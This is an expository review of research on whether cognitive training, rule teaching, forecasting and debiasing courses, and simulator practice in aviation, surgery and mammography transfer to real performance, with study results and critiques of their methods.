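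In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined 14 meta-analyses with a total of 21,968 participants. They first estimated how much working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which they counted as near transfer. In a second model, they estimated its effect on far-transfer tests such as reasoning and language. In a third, they added far-transfer results for chess, music lessons, video games and exergames, which combine physical exercise with mental tasks. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

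| | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after both adjustments, although it is modest. The adjusted effect was largest in children without learning disabilities, at 0.49, compared with 0.14 in adults. Far transfer is small before the adjustments and disappears after them.

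Publication bias arises because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal than those with exciting results. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, researchers can fit a line through the results and extend it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Sala and colleagues used several such methods and, when their main test showed no clear sign of a real effect, generally chose the estimate closest to zero. This choice makes an answer of exactly zero more likely.

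Before any correction for publication bias, the average far-transfer effect across the 134 samples with active control groups was already only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Even an effect of 0.07 would be too small for most people to care about.

### Why the control group matters

A passive control group carries on as normal between the two tests, while an active one does something else that is mentally demanding and that participants could believe would help them. People who have spent five weeks on a programme they were told would sharpen their minds may try harder on the final test, and researchers can't distinguish this extra effort from a real improvement in ability if they use only a passive control group.

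Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive training* describes a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of one kind of working-memory training in older adults. Nearly all of the studies found medium to large effects, even on far-transfer tests, but their control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another team compared the same kind of training with a demanding visual search task and found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

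Gobet and Sala also discuss a rival analysis by Au and colleagues, who found no meaningful difference between passive and active control groups. They object that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer. In their own work, they found placebo effects in far-transfer tests of working-memory training, but not in studies of video games. An active control group therefore doesn't always change the result, but researchers can't know beforehand whether it will.

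A group of 48 cognitive-training researchers objected, much as Barnett and Ceci had, that every programme is different and an overall average may hide the ones that work. Sala and colleagues had checked for this and found that far-transfer results varied no more between programmes than chance would produce. However, only three of the chess studies had an active control group, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from chess. The typical study in the field had about 20 people per group, but an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 requires about 175 per group.

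Others have suggested that training helps only some people. Gobet and Sala reply that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, the training must make other people worse, which is hard to believe of a memory game.

### Why skills stay where people learned them

The usual explanation is that expertise consists largely of patterns from one field. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of chess pieces, which do not help with reading a budget. Sala and colleagues cite evidence that experts perform significantly worse even when they move to another part of their own field. Some people do excel in several fields, but Sala and colleagues attribute this to high general ability, which helps them learn each one faster.

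Even near transfer may come from learning a trick rather than a better memory. Gobet and Sala describe an experiment in which people learned a visualisation strategy for the *n*-back task. They then did better on some measures in new *n*-back tasks, but not on working-memory tasks with a different structure. Steve Faloon's method of remembering digits as running times had the same limitation, since it didn't help him remember letters.

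If this explanation is right, an alignment researcher who solves logic puzzles every morning will mostly get better at logic puzzles. But some general benefits are still possible. Sala and colleagues acknowledge that education has a modest but fairly consistent effect on cognitive test scores. This may be partly because years of schooling also teach a great deal of specific knowledge.

### Music lessons

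Music may be an exception. In a later paper, Sala and Gobet found no benefit from music lessons in studies that had active control groups or assigned people at random. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyses that paper. Sala and Gobet had left out tests close to what the music groups had practised, but kept tests close to what the control groups had practised. If the control group has had language lessons, for example, a language test is near transfer for them and far transfer for the music group, so the comparison is unfair to music.

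The reanalysis found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.23, which would put the average person with music training ahead of about 59% of those without it. This is a good reason to doubt that music training has no effect, but it gives adults little reason to expect that learning the violin would improve their decisions at work.

### Twenty years after speed training

Sala and colleagues looked only at tests taken straight after training, so they would have missed any benefit that took years to appear. The longest follow-up comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that randomly assigned 2,802 people aged 65 or over to speed, memory or reasoning training, or to a control group that got no training. Training took up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. In speed training, people picked out objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times, and the task got harder as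 they improved.

Early results from the ACTIVE trial were mixed. At ten years, the speed group's risk of dementia was 29% lower than the control group's, according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*, but the confidence interval ran from a 50% reduction to almost none. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) introduced new work on ACTIVE in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* by conceding that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

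*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) linked 2,021 of the participants to their medical insurance records. Over 20 years, doctors diagnosed dementia in 49% of the control group and 44% of the speed group, a difference that could be due to chance. The memory and reasoning groups had similar rates to the speed group, so the main comparison gives no reason to think speed training works better than the other two kinds.

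The result that made the news came from a subgroup. Some participants who had finished at least eight sessions were randomly assigned to extra sessions one and three years later. Among people who had speed training and the extra sessions, the rate of diagnosis was 25% lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval 5% to 41% lower). Speed training without the extra sessions made no difference.

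In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent objected that this comparison was unfair. The control group included everybody, while the subgroup excluded people who had dropped out of the training, perhaps because they were already in poorer health. The researchers had also compared six subgroups with the control group without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If training did nothing and the six comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result.

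Poor health among the dropouts can't be the whole explanation, because people who finished the speed training but had no extra sessions did no better than the control group. The fairest test compares those two sets of finishers, since chance decided who got the extra sessions. The rate of diagnosis was 19% lower in those who did, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to no difference. That is promising enough to justify another trial, preferably with an active control group. (One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed-training software.)

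In 2025 another American trial, US POINTER, reported cognitive benefits after two years of a lifestyle programme. Coe and colleagues point out that such programmes combine mental training with things like exercise and heart checks, so nobody can tell which part helped. None of these trials tested judgment. Delaying dementia would be valuable, but it would not show that speed training helps a healthy 40-year-old choose between two job applicants.

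### Teaching a rule

Someone who wants to think better about many subjects could learn a general rule, such as the law of large numbers, instead of trying to strengthen a general ability. The average of a large sample is likely to be closer to the true average than the average of a small one. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample size halves the error.

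Suppose a baseball player gets a hit in 30% of his attempts in the long run. After 20 attempts, there is about a 23% chance that he has a hit in at least 40% of them. After 500 attempts, the chance is practically zero. This is why some player usually has a very high average in the first weeks of a season, but nobody does by the end. The same reasoning applies to a small school with brilliant exam results or an applicant who was charming in a half-hour interview.

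In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues studied whether people could learn such rules in one context and use them in another. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett tested a short lesson on the law of large numbers. Some people read an explanation of the rule, some studied worked examples, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then answered questions about everyday situations. The explanation and the examples each led to more statistical answers, and people who had both improved most. Studying examples of one type of problem also helped people with other types.

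The baseball phone call comes from the same research. Interviewers phoned students taking a statistics course, either at the beginning or the end of term, and said they were doing a survey about sport. They asked why early-season batting averages are sometimes higher than anyone manages over a whole season. Students at the end of the course were more likely to give a statistical explanation, although nothing in the call had reminded them of the course.

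Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett later followed graduate students for two years. Psychology students got much better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems and medical students improved somewhat, while law and chemistry students hardly improved. These results fit what their courses taught, but the students chose their own subjects, so the study is weaker evidence than the experiment.

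Some abstract rules were harder to teach. Patricia Cheng, Nisbett and others found that a course in formal logic did little to help students work out which cases could break a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Short training in how obligations work helped more. Nisbett's group thought that people learn a rule more easily if they already have a rough version of it. For example, most people know that one bad meal doesn't prove a restaurant is bad, and a lesson on sample size can build on that.

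These results are compatible with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory. A batting average and a school's exam results look different, but both are averages of cases that vary by chance, so a student who learns the rule with one can apply it to the other. Someone who has practised matching letters in the *n*-back task for a month has learned nothing from it that they can apply to a school's results.

### Noticing where the rule applies

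*A Special Issue Introduction* (2026) describes far transfer as requiring people to abstract a principle from one context and recognise its relevance in another that looks different. According to *Transfer*, a review of research on biology teaching, students often know the material but do not realise that it applies.

To apply the law of large numbers, a person has to notice that something is a sample, which is easy with dice but harder with people. An interviewer can feel that half an hour with an applicant has revealed the applicant's character, even though the applicant might have behaved differently on another day. In Fong and colleagues' research, people used statistical reasoning much less for personal judgments like this than for problems with an obvious element of chance.

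Noticing that the rule applies also gets harder with time. In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett taught the rule with examples from either sport or ability tests. Straight after the lesson, people did equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later, they did worse on the subject they had not studied, though still better than people who had no lesson.

The choice of examples may help people apply what they learn to another subject. In *The Cognitive Costs of Context*, students learned the same material through examples about either mathematics grades or lamps. They improved by 0.32 points on questions about the subject in their examples and by 0.36 on questions about the other one. When the examples came in an immersive story, students improved by 0.31 points on the other subject, compared with 0.40 when the story was plainer. Vivid details may make a principle harder to apply outside the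 story that taught it. The difference was small, though, and the study had no untrained group, so some of the overall gain may have come from taking the test twice.

The statistical reasoning studies mostly scored people's answers to short questions, which is easier than making a good decision at work. An interviewer may explain sample size perfectly on a test and still hire someone because of one charming interview. Trials of forecasting and debiasing courses come closer to testing whether people use such rules when making judgments. A course could also set problems without indicating which rule they need, because students don't practice recognizing the rule when the problems are in a chapter headed "Sample size".

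## Can forecasting and bias training improve judgment?

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, also used the tournament to run experiments. The psychologist Barbara Mellers led the team with Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study had shown how overconfident political experts were.

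Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of the tournament in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They recruited 2,246 volunteers, all with degrees, and randomly assigned them to get training or not, and to work alone or with others. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time.

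### The Brier score

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave it, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The Brier score is the sum of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score.

Suppose a forecaster gives Berlusconi a 90% chance of leaving office, and so a 10% chance of staying. If he leaves, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If he stays, it is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecast of 50% would score 0.50 either way.

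The tournament averaged the score over every day that a question was open, which rewarded people for being right early. If someone said 30% for the first 60 days of a 100-day question and 80% for the last 40, and the event happened, their average score would be 0.62. Someone who said 50% on the first day and never changed it would do better.

Forecasters score best on average by saying what they really think. Lower scores are better, and if an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will score 0.42 on average, while a forecast of 100% will score 0.60.

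The score also rewards resolution. In the town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who always says 30% will average 0.42. One who can sort the days into halves, and correctly gives one half a 10% chance of rain and the other 50%, will average 0.34, although both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

### An hour of training

The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start with a comparison class, a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome they were forecasting had occurred. It also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common errors such as overconfidence.

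In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in other four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. But events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so only an average over many questions can show whether the method works.

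Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report the averages for people who worked alone in all four years of the tournament.

| Year | Untrained people | Their average score | Trained people | Their average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

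Adjusted for the difficulty of the questions people chose, these gains are about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is a lot for an hour of training. In the first year, another 113 people learned to think through different scenarios instead, and they improved by 11%.

Chang and colleagues left out anyone who had answered 30 or fewer questions, which could bias the comparison if training made some people more likely to give up. However, Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis of the first year and still found a clear benefit.

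Forecasting in an earlier year did not significantly improve people's scores. In the second year, untrained people who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. The returning forecasters had seen their scores throughout the first year, but apparently learned less from them than other people learned from an hour of instruction. When Karelaia and Hogarth combined other researchers' studies, they similarly found that people gained more from hearing how the cues worked than from seeing outcomes.

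People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate. This may be because revising is good practice, but revising also lets people use later news, and people chose for themselves how often to do it. Training still improved accuracy after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for when and how often people forecast.

It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained people could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Forecasts based on a comparison class averaged 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked, but questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. Forecasts that mentioned a post-mortem averaged 1.04, presumably because people do post-mortems when they have just got something badly wrong. A module on political science, added in the third year, did not appear to help.

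*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes 743 of the volunteers as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Within this group, the more able volunteers forecast better, but after the first year there was no sign that training helped them more or less than it helped the others.

### Teams and superforecasters

Working in a team helped more than training did. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month.

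| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, about 2% of the total. Mellers and colleagues put them in five elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that for two years in a row their scores did not fall back towards the average, which they should have done if the forecasters had just been lucky.

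This is good evidence that some people are better forecasters than others, but it doesn't show how to turn an ordinary forecaster into a superforecaster. The superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. No comparable group of top performers stayed in ordinary conditions, so we can't tell how much of their lead came from talent, effort or working with other top forecasters.

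### Calibration training

Training made forecasters less overconfident, but they remained somewhat so. The worst errors came from people who were certain too early. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

Calibration is easy to practise because trainees can answer a hundred factual questions in an afternoon, say how sure they are of each answer and then check whether they were right. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes how Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, developed a calibration game for its staff and released it to the public.

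Doing well at such a game does not guarantee good calibration at work. Weather forecasters, who are well calibrated about rain, are overconfident on general knowledge questions. Some claims about training confidence have also failed in later tests. In one set of experiments, people seemed to get better at judging their own accuracy on a perceptual task. When the researchers repeated the experiment with clearer instructions and rewards in every session, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

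### Games and videos about bias

IARPA also paid for training to reduce particular errors of reasoning. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two computer games that took about an hour and two half-hour videos. In the first game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and decides which evidence to collect. Experts then explain the errors, and the player gets personal feedback and practice problems.

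One of the errors was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Suppose someone bakes an unusually good cake with honey instead of sugar, margarine instead of butter and a different flour. To find out whether the honey made the difference, they should go back to sugar and keep everything else the same. Many people would rather keep the honey and change the rest.

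Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to train with a game or a video and measured their errors before training, immediately afterwards, and 8 or 12 weeks later.

| | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | Fall in errors straight after | Fall in errors at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game (8 weeks) | 1.68 | 1.11 | 46% | 35% |
| First video (8 weeks) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 19% | 20% |
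| Second game (12 weeks) | 1.74 | 1.16 | 32% | 24% |
| Second video (12 weeks) | 1.75 | 1.07 | 26% | 19% |

These effect sizes can't be compared with the much smaller ones from the tournament. The published statistics imply that Morewedge and colleagues divided the average change by how much people's changes varied, rather than by how much their scores varied. There was also no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. At both tests, people who played the first game did better than those who watched its video. Retesting cannot explain that difference, but the game also took twice as long as the video.

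### A decision about a race

One objection to these results is that people knew they were taking a test of bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore hid the test in a case study assigned in an ordinary class. They offered the first game to business students in Paris as training in managerial decision-making. Some students played it before the case study and others were due to play it afterwards, but nobody told them that the game and the case study were connected.

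In the case, the leader of a motor-racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. Racing looks profitable, and a graph of the failures shows no clear link with temperature. Only students who compare it with a second graph, of the races without failures, will see that the engine is almost certain to fail. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

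Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to make the wrong choice, though most of them still made it. The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* said 29%, but a later version gives 19%.

The students had picked their own training dates, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after. The gap was larger in this group, at 48.0% against 72.7%, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation.

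How long the benefit lasted is less clear. Among students who had trained 11 days or less before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had trained about six or seven weeks before. The rate in this later group was still lower than the untrained group's, but with so few students that difference could easily be chance. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that this was a single field experiment and needs replication.

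### Trials from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence suggests that most courses have modest effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 trials that could be combined, training reduced errors by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, and there were some signs of publication bias.

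Swaryandini and colleagues thought some errors were particularly hard to correct, such as judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. That is surprising, because this error fell the most in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment. In *Change my mind* (University of Queensland, 2025), Swaryandini says courses covering a range of biases helped most.

Training also seems to work on professionals. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a lecture and the racing case to analysts who had helped write a European country's national risk assessment. The 56 analysts with usable results showed less confirmation bias than students did, even on questions unrelated to their work. Both groups improved after about 40 minutes of training, but the second test came on the same day, there was no untrained group,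 and nobody checked whether the analysts' risk estimates became more accurate.

A longer course may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports a field experiment in which a college class reduced some biases by more than 0.80 standard deviations, and the reductions lasted at least 16 months.

### Lasting skill and temporary help

Forecasts can improve without the forecaster becoming more skilled. Teammates in the tournament shared news and criticised each other's reasoning, so they may have forecast better only while they had that help. Training may also have worked partly because people could reopen the material whenever they liked. Morewedge and colleagues' follow-up tests are better evidence of lasting learning, since people took them weeks after their only session with the game or video.

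The same question arises when people forecast with an AI assistant. Suppose a group averages 0.40 alone and 0.30 with the assistant (lower is better), and then loses access to it. If their average returns to 0.40, the assistant improved their forecasts but not their skill. If they score 0.35, they have probably learned something, and if they score 0.45, they may have got out of the habit of thinking for themselves. To tell these outcomes apart, a trial needs a final round in which everyone works alone and a comparison group who never had the assistant. An employer may care only about the assisted score if the assistant is always available, but staff who have to notice its mistakes need skill of their own.

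### Longer horizons and choices of strategy

The longest question in the first two years of the tournament was open for 418 days, so we can learn little from the tournament about forecasts for ten years ahead. Forecasts made a few months before the deadline were already much less accurate than those made close to it. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in a question's first week (lower is better). Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.50. Training improved first-week forecasts in the first year, but its effect on them in the second year was not statistically significant.

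Comparison classes could still help with longer forecasts. Someone who knows how often similar ten-year projects have failed has a better starting point than someone who knows only the plan for the current one. But there may be few similar projects, and the forecaster will wait ten years to find out whether the comparison was good.

Choosing a strategy also involves more than forecasting. The intelligence agencies supplied the tournament's questions, and each had a definite answer. A grant-maker could use the same methods to estimate the chance that a project will publish its results within a year. They would still have to judge whether the results would matter and whether another project, perhaps one nobody has proposed, would be better. The racing case is closer to a real decision, but the students chose between only two options and already had both graphs.

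## Do skills learned on simulators carry over to real work?

A student pilot cannot safely practise on a real engine fire, and few patients would agree to a surgeon's first attempt at an operation. Trainees therefore practise on surrogate tasks, which stand in for the real ones because they are safer, cheaper or quicker to score. A flight simulator also lets an instructor stop after a bad landing and set up the same approach again. The racing case that the Paris business students worked on was also a surrogate, for a kind of decision that most managers rarely face.

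### Hours saved in the air

Aviation researchers measure how much a simulator helps with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

*transfer effectiveness ratio = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed after using it) ÷ hours in the simulator*

Suppose students normally need 10 flight hours to reach the required standard, but need only 7 after spending 5 hours in a simulator. They have saved 3 flight hours, so the ratio is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% as much as an hour in the air.

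Stanley Roscoe, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, expected the first hours in a simulator to save more flying time than later hours. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) tested this in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*. They randomly assigned beginners learning to fly a Piper Cherokee to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer. The table gives the results for students who passed the final flight check.

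| Hours in trainer | Students who passed | Average flight hours | Flight hours saved per trainer hour | Flight hours saved per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, while the last four of the eleven hours saved about 40 minutes. With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the plane $22, so another hour in the trainer was worth paying for only if it saved at least 0.73 of an hour in the air. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that the savings fell below this level between the fourth and fifth hours. At those prices, three hours in the trainer saved each student a net $66 or so, but eleven hours cost $11 more than they saved.

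The exact savings are uncertain. The end of the semester limited how long slow learners could take, which made the flight times more alike. When Povenmire and Roscoe estimated when each student had reached a fixed standard, the average savings were similar, but the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. They also counted only students who passed. The 11-hour group had the lowest pass rate, so its average may leave out more of the weaker students, although the differences in pass rates could also be due to chance.

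The result may also depend on how people use the trainer. In an experiment three years earlier, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, compared with about 7 in the later experiment. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had lost enthusiasm for trainers that kept breaking down.

In *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, Rantanen and Talleur reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use the trainers. The ratio also leaves out one of the main benefits of simulators, practice for emergencies. Students don't practise on real engine fires, so there is no saving in real practice to measure.

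### Learning to operate in virtual reality

Surgeons can test whether simulator skills carry over by watching trainees operate and recording their mistakes. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 16 surgical residents (doctors training to be surgeons) to normal training, either alone or with added simulator practice.

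The simulator had two long instruments like those in keyhole surgery, but its screen showed simple shapes instead of organs. Residents held a sphere inside a virtual cube and touched it with a simulated burning tool. They practised in sessions of about an hour until they matched the standard of four experienced surgeons twice in a row, with both hands, which took three to eight sessions.

Each resident then helped a senior surgeon remove a patient's gallbladder. The surgeon did not know which residents had used the simulator, and neither did the two researchers who watched videos of the residents separating the gallbladder from the liver. For each minute of video, the researchers noted whether any of eight kinds of error had occurred. Residents who had used the simulator averaged 1.19 errors, compared with 7.38 for the others. The senior surgeon had to take over only from residents without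 simulator training.

This way of counting gives slow operations more chances to collect errors, and the simulator group finished 29% sooner on average. But that difference is far too small to explain why the other group made six times as many errors. A bigger problem is that the simulator group had several extra hours of supervised teaching that emphasised avoiding errors, while the other group had nothing in its place. Walsh (2014), in *Comment on “Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance”*, makes this objection to a trial of training in spinal anaesthesia, arguing that it is unsurprising that people who get more good teaching do better.

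Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency* describes a German trial in which medical students removed gallbladders from dead pigs. Students who had trained on simulators were about a quarter faster than untrained students and made fewer movements, but experts did not rate their surgery significantly higher. In *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance*, Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues (2021) had 12 urology residents remove kidneys from pigs. Training significantly improved efficiency, but not operating time or the other four rated skills. The researchers could easily have missed a real benefit with so few residents.

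### Following the patients

Fewer errors on video should be good for patients, but researchers can also measure patient outcomes directly. The best-known example is training doctors to insert a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. A doctor who does this badly can damage a blood vessel or let bacteria into the blood.

At a hospital in Chicago, residents practised inserting catheters on a simulator before doing it in intensive care. *Simulation-based mastery learning reduces complications during central venous catheter insertion* (Barsuk, McGaghie and colleagues, 2009) compared 76 of these residents with 27 who had learned in the traditional way, on patients. The simulator group had fewer complications. However, this was not a randomised trial, and the data on complications came from surveys of the residents.

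Infections are a more objective measure. In *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* (2009), Barsuk and colleagues found that infections fell in one intensive care unit after 92 residents had trained on the simulator. Residents inserted 98% of the catheters, according to Relias Media's *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect*. The hospital had also introduced other precautions, such as full-body drapes and a better skin disinfectant, but according to the same source it did so in August 2005, sixteen months before the simulator training began. These precautions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though staff may have got better at following them.

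Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues later took the course to a community hospital and again found fewer infections (*Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated bloodstream infections*, 2014). This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

Some of this evidence comes from randomised trials. In *Performance of medical residents in sterile techniques*, residents who had simulator training and a video used better sterile technique than those who had only the video. Infections also fell, but only after the unit had introduced the training more widely, so that result did not come from the randomised comparison. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care*, a review of 38 papers, includes a trial that randomly assigned 90 trainees to extra simulator practice and 95 to the usual training. The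 simulator group was significantly more likely to get the needle into a patient's vein at the first attempt.

Many of the other catheter studies in that review compared trainees with earlier trainees who had not taken the course. In one, a four-hour course for 69 residents appeared to save $700,000 a year by preventing infections. Other improvements at the hospital may have produced part of that saving.

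Reviews of medical simulation in general are also favourable. *Simulations as a mode of clinical training in healthcare professions* summarises a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical education. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the catheter studies, so the meta-analysis is not an independent check on those studies. *Application of Mixed Reality for Ophthalmic Clinical Skills and Diagnosis* cites another review, by Cook and colleagues, in which simulation had large effects on knowledge and skills but only moderate effects on patients, whose recovery depends on many things besides one trainee's skill.

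Simulation can also replace some practice with patients, much as the ground trainer replaced some flying. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* covers three studies that compared whole courses with more or less simulation. Two found similar results, including licensing exam pass rates, and the third found that students who had more simulation did better.

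### Practice at reading mammograms

Unlike inserting a catheter, which is mostly a motor skill, reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is mostly a matter of judgment. The radiologist must decide whether a faint shadow is suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists often don't find out whether they were right, so several countries have developed test sets of old mammograms from women whose later health is known. A radiologist can read a hundred of these mammograms and get a score straight away.

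Two numbers describe the results. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall. A radiologist who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared 83 American radiologists' scores on test sets with their results at work. On test sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, the correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.46 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69) and 0.24 for specificity. The correlations were close to zero on sets with 30 cancers.

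The clinic results were rough measures of skill because the radiologists had seen an average of only 26 cancers each in three years. If a radiologist's true sensitivity is 87%, luck will typically move a score based on 26 cancers by six or seven percentage points, which weakens any correlation with that score. But this does not explain why the sets with more cancers did worse, since a score based on 30 cancers should be more reliable than one based on 15.

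Earlier studies had conflicting results about which test scores reflected performance at work. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study of 27 radiologists in which specificity on the test correlated with specificity at work, but sensitivity did not. In another study, of 20 radiologists, a measure of how well they located cancers correlated with their clinical results, but specificity did not.

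In Britain, everyone who reads screening mammograms has to take part in a test-set scheme called PERFORMS. Among 452 readers in England, test scores correlated only weakly with real results (between 0.15 and 0.26), explaining at most 7% of the variance. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) overstate this link when they say, in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*, that the scheme accurately reflects performance in real life. It may still help to identify readers who are struggling, since those with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for everyone else.

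### Does the practice improve real readings?

Radiologists can get better at reading test sets of mammograms. Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, randomly assigned radiologists to a DVD course, a one-day seminar or a control group, and 102 finished the trial. Both courses used the same 40 mammograms, with expert radiologists explaining why each woman did or did not need more tests.

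On a new test set some months later, the DVD group had improved more than the control group at spotting the abnormalities that experts would have followed up. Its recalls were also more likely to be justified. The seminar group had lower specificity than the control group, meaning it recalled more healthy women. A live course with experts is not necessarily better than a self-paced disc. But Geller and colleagues did not measure whether either course changed how radiologists read mammograms at work.

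Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers in real screening from two years before their first test set to two years after it. The readers' median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 mammograms, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.06). At the typical reader's workload, it amounts to about two more cancers detected a year, too few for a reader to notice.

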